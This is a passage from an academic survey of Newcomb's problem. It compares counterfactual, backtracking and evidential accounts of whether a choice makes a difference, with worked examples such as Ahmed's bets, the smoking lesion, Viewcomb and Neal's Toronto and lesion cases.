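| **Bet B** | +$10 | −$1 |

Bet B looks better in both columns, as two-boxing does in Newcomb's problem. But you are almost certain that the laws are deterministic, and if they are, taking A means that Q is true and you win $1, while taking B means that Q is false and you lose $1. Hedden argues that CDT goes wrong here by treating Q, which concerns the remote past and the laws, as a fixed state beyond the agent's control.

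Gallow replies that CDT was a counterfactual theory all along. All of its founders except Brian Skyrms stated it with counterfactuals, and Skyrms accepted a counterfactual version. In Gallow's view, they kept the word "causal" because the theory directs agents to what they can influence, and because the word left room for disagreement about what influence is. Hedden himself accepts that every existing version of CDT advises against throwing in the window case.

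Lewis's formula also handles the walk, since its outcomes include the act. Gallow assigns a value of 4 to a walk with cake, 2 to a walk with jello, 2 to staying at home with cake, and 0 to staying at home with jello. If cake and jello are equally likely, the formula gives ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 for the walk and ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1 for staying at home.

Gallow thinks that Hedden, in discussing the bets, conflates two definitions of "dependency hypothesis". Skyrms's dependency hypotheses describe the factors outside the agent's influence, whereas Lewis's describe how what she cares about depends on her choice. Q can't be a dependency hypothesis in Lewis's sense, because if you take A, Q is true but would have been false if you had taken B. Which bet CDT favours then depends partly on *backtracking*, that is, whether the past would have been slightly different if you had chosen differently.

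Gallow has the stronger argument about the window and the walk. The bets are harder, but they don't affect the verdict on the opaque box. Hedden's counterfactuals, read in the standard way, also hold the box's contents fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently. But a two-boxer can't use such counterfactuals to prove that her choice doesn't influence the box. By Gallow's definition, a causal counterfactual holds fixed everything except the choice and what it influences, so she already assumes this when she claims that an empty box would still have been empty if she had one-boxed. Her support has to come from the story, in which the predictor finishes before she chooses.

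### A causal path from the agent's theory to the box

The usual graph doesn't show where the agent's disposition comes from. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) adds a node for the decision theory the agent follows. One arrow runs from this node to her act, and another runs to the prediction, because a predictor might pick up signs of her theory in her eye movements, body language or brain activity. There is still no arrow from the act to the prediction. Sjölander calls it logically impossible for the act to affect the prediction, since the prediction comes first.

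He then takes the position of a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one theory. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing prediction would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. If followers of CDT all two-box and followers of EDT all one-box, the average winnings under CDT exceed those under EDT by

$1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000.

CDT does better only if Δ is below 0.001. A predictor who relied on age, sex and education alone would not notice that people had changed their theory, so Δ would be zero and people would get $1,000 more with CDT. If the predictor remained 99% accurate after the change, Δ would be 0.98 and people would get $979,000 more with EDT.

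This purely causal calculation can favour the theory that recommends one-boxing. But the policy-maker intervenes on people's theories before the predictor examines them, while the agent in front of the boxes can only choose between one box and two. In Sjölander's model, the theory the agent follows, but not her decision, makes a causal difference to the contents of the opaque box.

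## Difference making as counterfactual dependence

On the counterfactual analysis, a decision makes a difference to something if that thing would have been different had the decision been different. This correctly implies that throwing the rock makes no difference to whether the window breaks if the window would have broken anyway. For the opaque box, the answer depends on how we read "would".

An example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, which McNamara discusses in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, shows the problem. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof, then steps back. One onlooker says that if he had jumped, he would have died. Another replies that Fred isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net below, so if he had jumped, he would have lived. Neither claim seems false. The first onlooker changes only the jump and leaves the scene without a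 net, while the second keeps Fred's character the same and adds a net. Lewis called a conditional that holds the past fixed a *standard* counterfactual, and one that lets the past vary with the present a *backtracking* counterfactual.

Now suppose that Ruth takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty and goes home with $1,000. What would she have got by one-boxing?

| Held fixed | Opaque box, had Ruth one-boxed | Her winnings | Compared with her actual $1,000 |
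|---|---|---|---|
| **The past (standard reading)** | Empty | $0 | $1,000 less |
| **The predictor's accuracy (backtracking reading)** | Full | $1,000,000 | $999,000 more |

On the standard reading, her decision made no difference to the opaque box and earned her $1,000, whereas on the backtracking reading it made a difference to the box and cost her $999,000.

### Lewis's reasons for holding the past fixed

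On the usual account, "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true if, among the possible worlds where A happens, B happens in the one most like ours. The result depends on which similarities count. For Lewis, the most similar world matches ours exactly until shortly before A, then differs just enough for A to happen. In Ruth's case, the two worlds diverge long after the predictor has set up the box. The box is empty in our world, so it is also empty in the world where she takes only that box.

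Lewis allowed that "would" is vague and that some contexts call for backtracking, but he did not think Newcomb's problem was one of them. Craig (1987) reports in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* that Lewis considered it essential that nothing the agent does now causally influences whether she gets the million. Lewis also argued that only standard counterfactuals show what an act would bring about.

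Gibbard and Harper turned the standard reading into a definition. They proposed that a state is causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would obtain given one act exactly when it would obtain given the other. They could then argue that the contents of the opaque box are independent of the choice. But the argument for the standard reading is that it tracks causal influence, and that argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that causal influence is what matters.

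### Horgan's case for holding the predictor's accuracy fixed

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, looked for a reason to backtrack that did not rely on counterfactuals. As Craig sets out the argument, the agent is virtually certain that the predictor has foreseen her choice correctly, whatever it is. She is therefore virtually certain that the predictor does not err in the actual world, and she may disregard worlds where the predictor errs when she decides. Among the remaining worlds, the opaque box is full in the closest one where she one-boxes and empty in the closest one where she two-boxes. The pasts of these worlds may differ slightly from the actual past, but Horgan thought it more important to preserve the predictor's accuracy. In his view, two-boxers could only repeat that taking both boxes would pay $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, which presupposes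 the standard reading.

Isaac Levi objected that nearly all the predictor's forecasts could be correct even if most one-boxers didn't find the million. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for ten people out of 1,000, and all ten do it. Of the other 990, 970 two-box as forecast and 20 one-box. Every one-boxing forecast is right, and so are 98% of the two-boxing forecasts, yet only ten of the 30 one-boxers find any money. Horgan replied by stipulating that nearly all past one-boxers got the million and nearly all past two-boxers got only the thousand. This stipulation is harmless, since the usual 99% accuracy for both one-boxers and two-boxers already implies it.

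Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's argument is circular. If the agent's confidence in the predictor is supposed to hold independently of what she does, the argument seems to assume that the predictor would have been right whichever option she took. Horgan answered that he meant independence from her *beliefs* about what she will do, since she can trust the predictor before she has any idea how she will choose.

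The blog post *against newcomb* (thiagovscoelho 2025) denies that she could know that her act will match the prediction. It argues that she would have to know both of them, or else know of a mechanism that connects them so tightly that deliberation has no role. This requirement is too strong, because people know that a good bathroom scale will show their weight correctly before they know either the weight or the reading. A long record of correct forecasts can justify similar trust in a predictor.

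Horgan's argument has a more serious weakness. Someone certain that her barometer is accurate should still admit that it would have been wrong if she had pushed the needle. Similarly, Ruth's confidence that the predictor *was* right about her doesn't show that it *would have been* right if she had acted differently. Her confidence supports the plain conditional "if I one-box, I will find a million", which Lewis and other two-boxers already accept. Horgan later called the debate a "hopeless stalemate", though Craig thinks he conceded too much.

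The two readings agree about a predictor who could not possibly err, such as the God of Craig's title. With such a predictor, no possible world contains both a one-boxer and an empty box, so even someone who wants to hold the past fixed has to say that Ruth's box would have been full if she had one-boxed.

Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues for Horgan's conclusion from what makes a predictor reliable. A predictor who often erred in possible worlds close to ours would be right in ours only by luck. So a reliable one must be right in nearby worlds too, including the nearest one in which Ruth one-boxes. The contents of the box then depend counterfactually on her choice, although she doesn't cause them. Dorst compares this with a trip to the zoo. If you go today, then a year ago you were one year away from going. That past fact depends on your decision, but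 your decision doesn't cause it. With utilities of 100 for the million, 101 for the million plus the thousand, and 10 for the thousand alone, Gibbard and Harper's formula gives one-boxing a value of 100 and two-boxing a value of 10. Dorst concludes that their theory is closer to EDT than it looks, unless causal decision theorists stop defining their view by counterfactuals.

The argument moves too quickly from "most nearby worlds" to "the nearest". By Lewis's measure, a world in which Ruth changes her mind at the last moment is nearer than one in which yesterday's prediction was different, and even a reliable predictor can be wrong in that one world. The zoo is also an imperfect parallel, because being a year away from a visit is partly a fact about today, while whether there is money in a box is not.

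Most writers have assumed that if the prediction depends counterfactually on the choice, one-boxing is rational. John Martin Fischer argued that a two-boxer could grant the backtracking conditionals and still rely on dominance. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, replied that this argument fails. Anyone who accepts Bales's link between difference making and rational choice, and who interprets difference making in terms of backtracking conditionals, cannot use Fischer's argument to defend two-boxing.

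### Noonan on what two-boxers are trying to achieve

In *Two-boxing is irrational*, Noonan points out that an agent who hasn't decided yet can sensibly say that if she were to one-box she would get a million, whereas it would be bizarre for her to say that she would get nothing. Backtracking is common enough elsewhere. For example, a man who insists on eight hours' sleep and got up at eight can truly say that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten.

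Because Gibbard and Harper can stipulate what their conditionals mean, Noonan rests his case on the agent's aims rather than on English usage. He asks what aim could justify two-boxing once the agent has settled on it. It cannot be to get the most money, since she believes she will get more if she one-boxes. It cannot be just to get more than nothing, since all her evidence suggests that one-boxing would achieve that too. The only aim left is to get more than she *would* get by one-boxing.

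According to Noonan, an aim of this kind justifies an act only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it produces an aim she can state without a "would". He gives the example of a businessman obsessed with outdoing his rival. The businessman can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly with some effort, or $3 million dishonestly, and he believes his rival would have made $1 million. His obsession therefore gives him the plain aim of making more than $1 million, which rules out the easy deal. The committed two-boxer believes one-boxing would get her nothing, so her plain aim could only be to get more than nothing. She has no grounds for denying that she will achieve this if she one-boxes.

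A two-boxer can reject Noonan's principle, but she may not need to. She can say that she aims to have the $1,000 in the transparent box, which she will have if she two-boxes and won't have if she one-boxes. Noonan could answer that she cares about her total, not which box it comes from. But she thinks the $1,000 is the only part of the total she can affect. Noonan's account of justification also requires that the act will *make it the case* that the aim is fulfilled. Two-boxers deny that leaving $1,000 behind makes it the case that there is a million in the other box, so the argument will persuade them only if they have already given up the causal reading of that phrase.

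### Bets on the laws and on the past

Holding the past fixed is difficult if the laws of nature are deterministic, because the initial state of the universe and the laws then together settle everything that happens, including Ruth's two-boxing. Had she one-boxed, either the initial state or the laws would have been different. Lewis let the laws differ. In his nearest world, a small violation of our laws, which he called a "miracle", takes place shortly before she chooses. Cian Dorr prefers to keep the laws and let the past differ all the way back, in microscopic details that leave visible history much as it was. On the counterfactual analysis, Ruth's decision therefore makes a difference either to whether a miracle occurs or to the state of the early universe, although nobody can cause a miracle or change the early universe.

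If a two-boxer had one-boxed, her opaque box would normally still have been empty on both accounts, because neither a small miracle in her brain nor displaced particles would have put the million dollars in it. The exception arises on Dorr's account when the predictor calculates her choice from the exact state of the universe and the true laws. The nearest world in which she one-boxes obeys those laws, so the predictor would have foreseen her choice and filled the box.

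Arif Ahmed devised bets in which this dependence creates a problem for CDT. In a version from Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that no miracle ever happens, and you must choose one of two bets.

| | No miracle | Miracle |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet A** | $10 | $0 |
| **Bet B** | $1 | $11 |

Bet A is obviously the better bet. But suppose you take it and win $10. On Lewis's account, if you had taken bet B instead, there would have been a miracle, and you would have won $11. Or suppose you take bet B and win $1. If you had taken bet A instead, there would again have been a miracle, and you would have won nothing. Either way, bet B looks $1 better. CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals therefore recommends bet B, even though you know that you will win $10 if you take bet A and $1 if you take bet B.

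Dorr's account avoids this result because it holds the laws fixed. But Gallow can relabel the columns so that the left one stands for the initial conditions that you know obtained and the right one for any others. On Dorr's account, if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions would have been different, so CDT again recommends bet B.

Adam Elga connected a bet of this kind to Newcomb's problem in a paper that Fusco answers in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. In both of the problems he compares, you are confident that a deterministic theory D is true. Let H be a description of the past that, together with D, implies that you will raise your hand. In one problem, raising your hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false, so it seems you should raise it. In the other, you get a million if H is true and an extra thousand if you keep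 your hand down. Raising your hand here corresponds to one-boxing.

Suppose you are 95% confident of D, whether you imagine your hand up or down. With your hand up, D can be true only if H is true, so H must be at least 95% likely. With your hand down, D can be true only if H is false, so H is at most 5% likely. One-boxing then has an expected payoff of at least $950,000, and two-boxing at most $51,000. Elga proves more generally that, as long as the million is large enough compared with the thousand, no single set of credences supports both betting on the laws and two-boxing.

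### Replies to these bets and what they mean for the box

Sandgren and Williamson answer that a counterfactual can be true and still give you no reason to act. Their character Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks 99% likely. She wins a $10,000 car if it is true and loses $10 if it is false, but she knows that its truth, together with the laws, would mean that she does not bet. Standard CDT scores betting at

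0.99 × $10,000 − 0.01 × $10 = $9,899.90,

although the only thing she can lawfully do by betting is lose $10. Sandgren and Williamson tell her to set aside any outcome that she knows would require a broken law, adjust her credences for what is left, and then apply CDT. Betting now scores −$10 and refusing scores zero.

In the ordinary Newcomb problem, all four outcomes are lawful for all the agent knows, so she excludes none of them. She holds the contents of the box fixed and two-boxes. If she were certain that the laws ruled out a mistaken prediction, the same procedure would exclude the outcomes in which the predictor errs, leaving $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

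Gallow holds both the laws and the initial conditions fixed. If you had chosen otherwise, no law would have been broken, and if you had chosen otherwise, the universe would have begun in the same way. He rejects the inference from these two claims to the conclusion that, if you had chosen otherwise, everything the laws and initial conditions jointly imply would still have been true, including your actual choice. Standard theories of counterfactuals accept this rule of inference. Without it, CDT recommends bet A under both sets of labels. The opaque box stays fixed too, because the choice doesn't influence it. McNamara also keeps two-boxing, but hopes to depart less from standard theories by letting context determine which worlds count as most similar.

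In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives up more of CDT. Kment argues that when you deliberate, you should hold fixed every fact that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and the past, and evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all of them. If those facts leave your choice open, this amounts to following CDT. If they determine your choice, the only facts compatible with one-boxing are ones that lead to it, so this amounts to following EDT. If you are unsure whether your choice is determined, Kment holds that you should take a weighted average of the two assessments.

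Kment accepts that this theory departs from CDT in some versions of Newcomb's problem. A rough calculation suggests how easily it can do so. Let w be the weight on the assumption that the choice is determined, the same for both options, and let the predictor be 99% accurate. One-boxing scores higher when

w × $979,000 > (1 − w) × $1,000,

that is, when w is above about 0.001. An agent who gives even a small weight to determinism should therefore take one box. She need not think that her choice causes anything in the opaque box, or that the box would have been different if she had chosen differently. Two-boxers may well see this as a reason to prefer one of the other replies.

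Fusco accepts Elga's algebra but denies that you must have the same credences in both problems. Learning what the prizes are can change how likely you think you are to raise your hand. If you trust a predictor, or a deterministic theory that plays the same role, this also changes your credences about the past. Philosophers already allow for such shifts in *Death in Damascus*, a case in which Death has written down the city where he expects to find you. The more confident you become that you will go to Damascus, the more likely you think it is that he wrote "Damascus", although going there doesn't change what he wrote. If Fusco is right, a causal decision theorist can bet on the laws in Elga's first problem and take the extra thousand in his second, while believing that she can't influence whether she gets the million. Fusco admits that it is strange for the prizes on offer to affect what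 one believes, but calls this a modest exception to the rule that beliefs and desires are independent.

### One analysis or two

Dorr's treatment of counterfactuals gives the right answer in Ahmed's original bet on the past, but Ahmed objects that a theory built on non-causal dependence no longer deserves the name "causal decision theory". The blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* replies that the objection relies on a specific view of causation that many defenders of CDT don't share. Whether "causal or counterfactual" names one analysis or two depends on which counterfactuals are meant. Gallow explains that Brian Skyrms stipulated that his counterfactuals should hold fixed everything except the choice and what it causally influences. On this reading, the counterfactual analysis is the same as the causal one. Lewis used ordinary English counterfactuals on their standard reading.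 These give a separate analysis, on which the laws depend on a choice in a deterministic world, but it agrees with the causal analysis that Ruth's box would still have been empty. Only Horgan's backtracking counterfactuals make the two analyses disagree about the opaque box in the ordinary Newcomb problem.

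## Difference making as evidence

On the evidential analysis, a decision makes a difference to B if the agent should give B one probability on the assumption that she takes that decision, and another on the assumption that she takes the alternative:

P(B | the decision) ≠ P(B | the alternative).

Subtracting one probability from the other shows how much difference the decision makes. For the full box and a predictor who is 99% accurate, this is

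P(full | one-boxing) − P(full | two-boxing) = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

So the agent's decision makes nearly the largest possible difference to the contents of the opaque box. This verdict requires only that, before the agent chooses, one-boxing is evidence of a full box and two-boxing is evidence of an empty one. It doesn't depend on what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Ruth, who took both boxes and found the opaque one empty, can accept the verdict and also accept that the box would still have been empty if she had taken it alone.

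A decision can make a difference in this sense even when EDT recommends taking both boxes, because EDT recommends one-boxing only if the difference is more than 0.001. If the predictor is 50.03% accurate, for example, the decision makes a difference of 0.0006 to the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both.

The analysis has an odd consequence because evidence runs in both directions. If one-boxing makes a full box more likely, then a full box makes one-boxing more likely, so the contents of the box also "make a difference" to the decision. In everyday speech, the weather makes a difference to the barometer, but the barometer doesn't make a difference to the weather. An evidentialist (a defender of EDT) can answer that only the decision is up to the agent, but she then has to explain "up to" without relying on causation.

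### Whose evidence counts

In the hair-colour case, an onlooker who knows only which button somebody pressed will calculate a difference of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98 for black hair, the same as for the full box. If the onlooker's probabilities were the relevant ones, pressing a button would make a difference to hair colour. But a blonde who knows her own hair colour gives black hair a probability of zero whichever button she presses, so the difference for her is zero.

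As in Bluecomb, the evidence has to be that of the agent who is choosing. The full condition is then

P(B | the decision and E) ≠ P(B | the alternative and E),

where E is everything she knows when she decides. This has a price. Whether a decision makes a difference now depends on what the agent knows, so two agents can make the same choice in the same physical situation, and only one of them makes a difference to the box.

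A good illustration is Neal's description of how an unscrupulous experimenter could stage Newcomb's problem today. The experimenter sorts people into categories by traits such as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course. The experimenter then puts a sample from each category through a fake Newcomb's problem, lying about the accuracy of the predictions, to find out how often people in that category one-box. After enough rounds, the advertised accuracy matches the real accuracy, and the experimenter can then tell participants the truth.

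One of Neal's examples divides people into two categories. The experimenter predicts one-boxing for everyone in the second category and for a random 13.9% of people in the first. The randomness makes the accuracy the same, 77%, for one-boxers and two-boxers. The numbers for 1,000 people are as follows:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers | Chance of a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First category** | 40 | 760 | 13.9% |
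| **Second category** | 110 | 90 | 100% |

About 116 of the 150 one-boxers find the million, and about 196 of the 850 two-boxers do. Someone who doesn't know her category should give a full box a probability of 0.77 if she one-boxes and 0.23 if she two-boxes, so her decision makes a difference of 0.54. If she learns that she is in the first category and how the experimenter treats it, her probability is 0.139 whatever she does. The difference falls to zero because the category screens off her choice from the contents of the box.

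Within each category, two-boxers are on average $1,000 richer than one-boxers, just as blondes who press "blonde" are richer than blondes who press "black". One-boxers are richer only when the categories are combined, with about $770,000 against $231,000 for two-boxers. A two-boxer will say that the combined figures are misleading for the same reason as in the hair-colour case, but an evidentialist will point out that the blonde knew her hair colour, whereas this agent doesn't know her category.

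Self-knowledge can also weaken the evidence without removing it. In another of Neal's calculations, the predictor is 70% accurate overall, and the agent knows that she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population but has no idea how its members tend to choose. She should be only about 63% confident that the predictor is right about her, so her decision makes a difference of 0.26 to the box instead of 0.4.

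Some philosophers think that in real life the difference always falls to zero. In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow describes José Luis Bermúdez's argument for this view. A realistic agent can collect all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses. She then learns nothing new about it from her choice, so EDT and CDT agree. Neal's experimenter is partly an answer to Bermúdez, since participants may be unable to find out which categories the experimenter uses. Neal admits that real people know a vast amount about themselves and that some of it could spoil the experiment.

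### Paying not to look

An agent can also learn what is in the box by looking inside. Wells describes a variant called Viewcomb, in which she may look into the opaque box for free before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. The predictor has forecast only whether she will take one box or two.

If she looks and sees a million dollars, the probability that the box is full is 1 whether she one-boxes or two-boxes, and if she sees nothing, it is 0 either way. Her decision therefore makes no difference to the contents, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

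A follower of EDT who can foresee this will not want to look. She knows that if she looks she will two-box, and that the predictor has probably foreseen it. If she pays the fee she will one-box, and the predictor has probably foreseen that instead. With a predictor who is 90% accurate, she expects

0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, less the fee, if she doesn't look, and

0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000 if she does.

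She will therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid looking into the box. A theorem by the statistician I. J. Good is usually taken to show that free evidence is always worth having before a decision, and Wells notes that EDT violates this principle here.

Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with him about EDT but think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because some rival theories also recommend one-boxing. Viewcomb fits the charge better, since the agent pays to stay ignorant.

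She can reply that the policy works. Wells grants that followers of EDT end up richer in Viewcomb than followers of CDT, even after paying the fee. He adds that people who look and then one-box regardless would be richer still. In his view, both groups owe their wealth to the predictor's favouritism rather than good decisions, so this reply only returns to the dispute about the winnings.

Looking in the box poses a problem for the analysis of difference making because it changes nothing about the box. If the agent's decision could make a difference to the contents a minute before she looked, it seems strange that it no longer can. Ahmed, whose reply Neal quotes, doesn't find this strange, because the agent faces a different problem once she no longer takes her acts to be symptoms of what is in the box. To insist that only a change in her *causal* beliefs could matter would assume that EDT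 is wrong.

That is a fair defence of EDT as a theory of choice, but it gives less support to the claim that EDT captures the everyday notion of making a difference. People may pray over a sealed envelope containing their exam results and stop once they have read them, but few would say that they lost an influence over the results by reading them.

### Symptoms and influences

Critics object that the evidential analysis confuses symptoms with influences. Their standard example is the *smoking lesion*, which *Functional Decision Theory* traces to Brian Skyrms. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She believes that smoking is harmless but strongly correlated with lung cancer, because a lesion tends to cause both. She would rather smoke than not, whether or not she gets cancer, but she cares far more about avoiding cancer.

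If Susan doesn't know whether she has the lesion, smoking is evidence that she does. On the evidential analysis, her decision seems to make a difference to the lesion, and EDT seems to tell her not to smoke. Neal knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain. A non-smoker could taunt a dying smoker by asking "If you're so smart, why are ya dying?", but the smoker can convincingly answer that she had the lesion through no fault of her own. Two-boxers argue by analogy that one-boxing can't put money in the box in Newcomb's problem, just as abstaining can't rid Susan of the lesion.

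Calvinists, in Gallow's example, face the same kind of choice every day. They hold that God decided long ago who will go to heaven. For a Calvinist, resisting a temptation, such as a second drink, is evidence that she is among the chosen, though nothing she does now can change whether she is. The evidential analysis implies that she makes a difference to God's decision each time she resists.

Neal's election example is stranger still. A selfish voter is both tolerant and conscientious. Tolerance inclines people to support the liberal candidate, and conscientiousness inclines them to support the conservative. She supports the liberal because her tolerance outweighs her conscientiousness, but most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks that conscientious people decide whether to vote in much the same way as she does, while others decide more impulsively. Her voting would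 therefore be evidence that many conscientious people are voting, which is bad news for her candidate. According to EDT, she should stay at home, even if voting is no inconvenience to her. On the evidential analysis, her voting for the liberal makes a difference in the conservative's favour.

### The tickle defence

Evidentialists usually answer with the *tickle defence*, which says that Susan has more evidence than the story mentions. The lesion makes people smoke by making them want to, and Susan can tell whether she wants to. Once she has noticed her craving, or "tickle", she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and smoking gives her no more.

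Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the version that Ellery Eells developed. Let A be the act of smoking, C the common cause of smoking and cancer, and T a complete description of the agent's beliefs and desires. Eells assumed that the common cause can affect what she does only through her beliefs and desires. Given T, then, smoking is equally likely with or without the cause:

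P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).

An agent who knows her own mind is certain of T, so it drops out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not C).

Probabilistic independence holds in both directions, so it follows that

P(C | A) = P(C | not A).

Smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, so the decision makes no difference to the lesion on the evidential analysis either, and EDT can recommend smoking. The same reply may help the Calvinist, who can feel how strongly she is tempted before she gives in or resists.

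But Eells also applied this reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the predictor relies on something that affects the agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires, and she knows them, then her choice is no evidence about what is in the box. EDT then recommends two-boxing, and the evidential and causal analyses agree that the contents of the box don't count. An evidentialist who wants to smoke *and* one-box needs the defence to work in Susan's case but not in Newcomb's problem.

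Ahmed has an argument that would give her this result. He made it about two similar people in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each decides whether to cooperate without knowing the other's choice, but it also applies to a predictor. Perhaps the agent and the other person share a way of deliberating that involves some chance. In that case, she would need to know which option her deliberation will end in, as well as her beliefs, desires and first inclinations. She can find that out only by deciding, so no tickle can screen off her choice before then.

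Other philosophers have tried to show that deliberation itself provides the missing self-knowledge. Richard Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge her options by the news value she expects them to have once she has made up her mind. Simon Huttegger's model, which Khan examines, tracks the agent's beliefs as she deliberates. She becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better, and as she learns what she will choose, her act provides less and less evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up two-boxing.

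Khan finds that the model works less well in a version of *Death in Damascus* where fleeing to the other city has a small cost. The outcome there depends on exactly how self-knowledge weakens the evidence, and one plausible way of specifying this gives no definite answer. She concludes that the approach needs more work before it can fully reconcile EDT with CDT. Even its success in Newcomb's problem would not count against Neal or Ahmed, who both hold that an agent whose self-knowledge screens off her choice isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

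### From the lesion to the box in four steps

Neal uses the smoking lesion to challenge one-boxers. The argument, published in August 2026, covers four problems, and Neal thinks CDT gives the right answer in each.

| Problem | What connects the choice with the bad news |
|---|---|
| **Lesion affecting desire** | A lesion that makes people want to smoke |
| **Lesion affecting decision rule** | A lesion that changes how people make decisions |
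| **Impersonal prediction** | Influences the agent shares with the rest of a population |
| **Standard Newcomb's problem** | Whatever lets the predictor tell one-boxers from two-boxers |

The first problem is Susan's. In the second, everybody wants to smoke and knows that the lesion, not smoking, causes cancer. Smokers and non-smokers have the same beliefs and desires, so the only explanation for the correlation is that the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. People with the lesion tend to reason like followers of CDT and smoke, while people without it tend to reason like followers of EDT and abstain. Both groups think they are being rational. Susan now has no tickle from which to infer whether she has the lesion, and smoking is evidence that she has it.

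Ahmed and Eells have dismissed this second problem. Ahmed argues that a realistic lesion would also promote smoking among people who had never heard of the correlation. Such people have no reason to abstain on either theory, so the lesion can't be working through their choice of theory. Neal answers that we can suppose everyone has heard of the correlation. Eells argues that a common cause could not affect which rule a *rational* agent follows. But the people in the story only have to be trying to be rational, and Neal observes that decades of debate about Newcomb's problem show that careful thinkers can persist in mistakes about decision theory.

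Neal would still smoke. Suppose you notice that people who make what you consider good decisions get cancer more often than people who make bad ones. You would hardly try to protect yourself by making decisions you consider bad. An evidentialist can reply that she doesn't consider abstaining a bad decision, so she isn't trying to be irrational for the sake of her health.

The third problem brings back the boxes, but with a single prediction for everyone. Take the adults of Toronto and suppose the agent knows that either 80% or 20% of them would one-box. If it is 80%, the predictor fills the opaque box for every participant. If it is 20%, the box is empty for every participant. At first she thinks the two possibilities equally likely, and she sees herself as a typical Torontonian. If she one-boxes, the probability of a full box is

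(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and if she two-boxes it is 0.2. EDT scores one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000. Yet every participant in Toronto has the same box, so the two-boxers are certain to leave $1,000 richer than the one-boxers. Nobody there can ask them why they aren't rich.

In the fourth problem, the predictor forecasts each person's choice separately, using categories. Neal pictures a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, their diet and the books they have read. The predictor might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores, and the agent doesn't know which. Neal argues that if she knew exactly what connected her choice with the prediction, she would see that she should take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible connection, she should take both even if she doesn't know which one is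 real.

Neal explains why so many people one-box by drawing on work by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky. They found that some people cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know what the other player has done, but would defect if they knew, whatever the other player had chosen. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking". They also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem for small stakes, with a fictitious computer program as the predictor, and 65% took one box. Neal suspects that the lesion case seems clear because the lesion is a single cause that is either present or absent, whereas the many possible influences behind a real prediction are hard to picture.

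Neal asks one-boxers to say where in this sequence they would first disagree with CDT. (The sequence applies only to predictors who rely on statistics. Neal favours one-boxing if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts.)

### Where an evidentialist can get off

An evidentialist can deny that Susan should smoke in the second problem, because her craving screens off her choice only in the first. Agreeing that Susan should smoke in the first problem then doesn't support smoking in the second. Neal finds the tickle defence "perhaps too clever" and suspects that people approve of smoking in the first problem because they see that it does no harm. If so, they should also approve of it in the second, since the causal facts are the same. Neal is right that this makes the second problem a better case to argue over than Newcomb's problem, with its elaborate predictor.

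She could also follow Ahmed in rejecting the second problem as impossible and wait until the third. This is harder to defend, because Ahmed's answer to the tickle defence assumed that a common cause can work through the way people deliberate. As Neal notes, it is odd to allow this for two prisoners and rule it out for a lesion.

She can respond to the third problem by saying that Toronto is only one case. Suppose half of all cities are like Toronto, with 80% one-boxers and full boxes, and the other half have 20% one-boxers and empty boxes. Then four in five one-boxers live in cities with full boxes, and overall one-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000. She doesn't know which kind of city she is in, so she may think these averages are the relevant ones. A two-boxer will answer that giving up $1,000 can't move her to another city.

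Neal's last step is that two-boxing is best whatever the connection, and therefore best when the connection is unknown. This won't persuade her, because it repeats the dominance argument, which she has already rejected on the grounds that her choice is evidence about the box.

Neal also discusses a test that an agent in the second problem could use to learn whether she has the lesion, and suggests that EDT would recommend paying for it and then smoking whatever the result. Wells's reasoning about Viewcomb supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose that avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000 and smoking $1,000, that half of all people smoke, and that 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers get cancer. Abstaining without the test has a score of $900,000. Taking the test and then smoking has a score of about $501,000 minus the test's price, because smoking after the test is no longer evidence either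 way. A follower of EDT would therefore turn the test down even if it were free.

She can hold this position consistently, but it commits her to saying that Susan, by putting away her cigarettes, makes a difference to whether she has had a lesion all along. This correctly describes the news Susan gets. But most people would say that she made no difference in the everyday sense, and that there was no point in giving up a harmless pleasure.

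## Arguments that the choice causes the contents of the opaque box

Some philosophers accept the causal analysis of difference making and still hold that the choice makes a difference to the contents of the opaque box. They have to dispute the standard causal graph, in which no path leads from the agent's choice to those contents. They might change what "cause" means, move the decision to a time before the prediction, or describe a predictor whose method changes the causal facts. If any of these arguments works, CDT recommends one-boxing.

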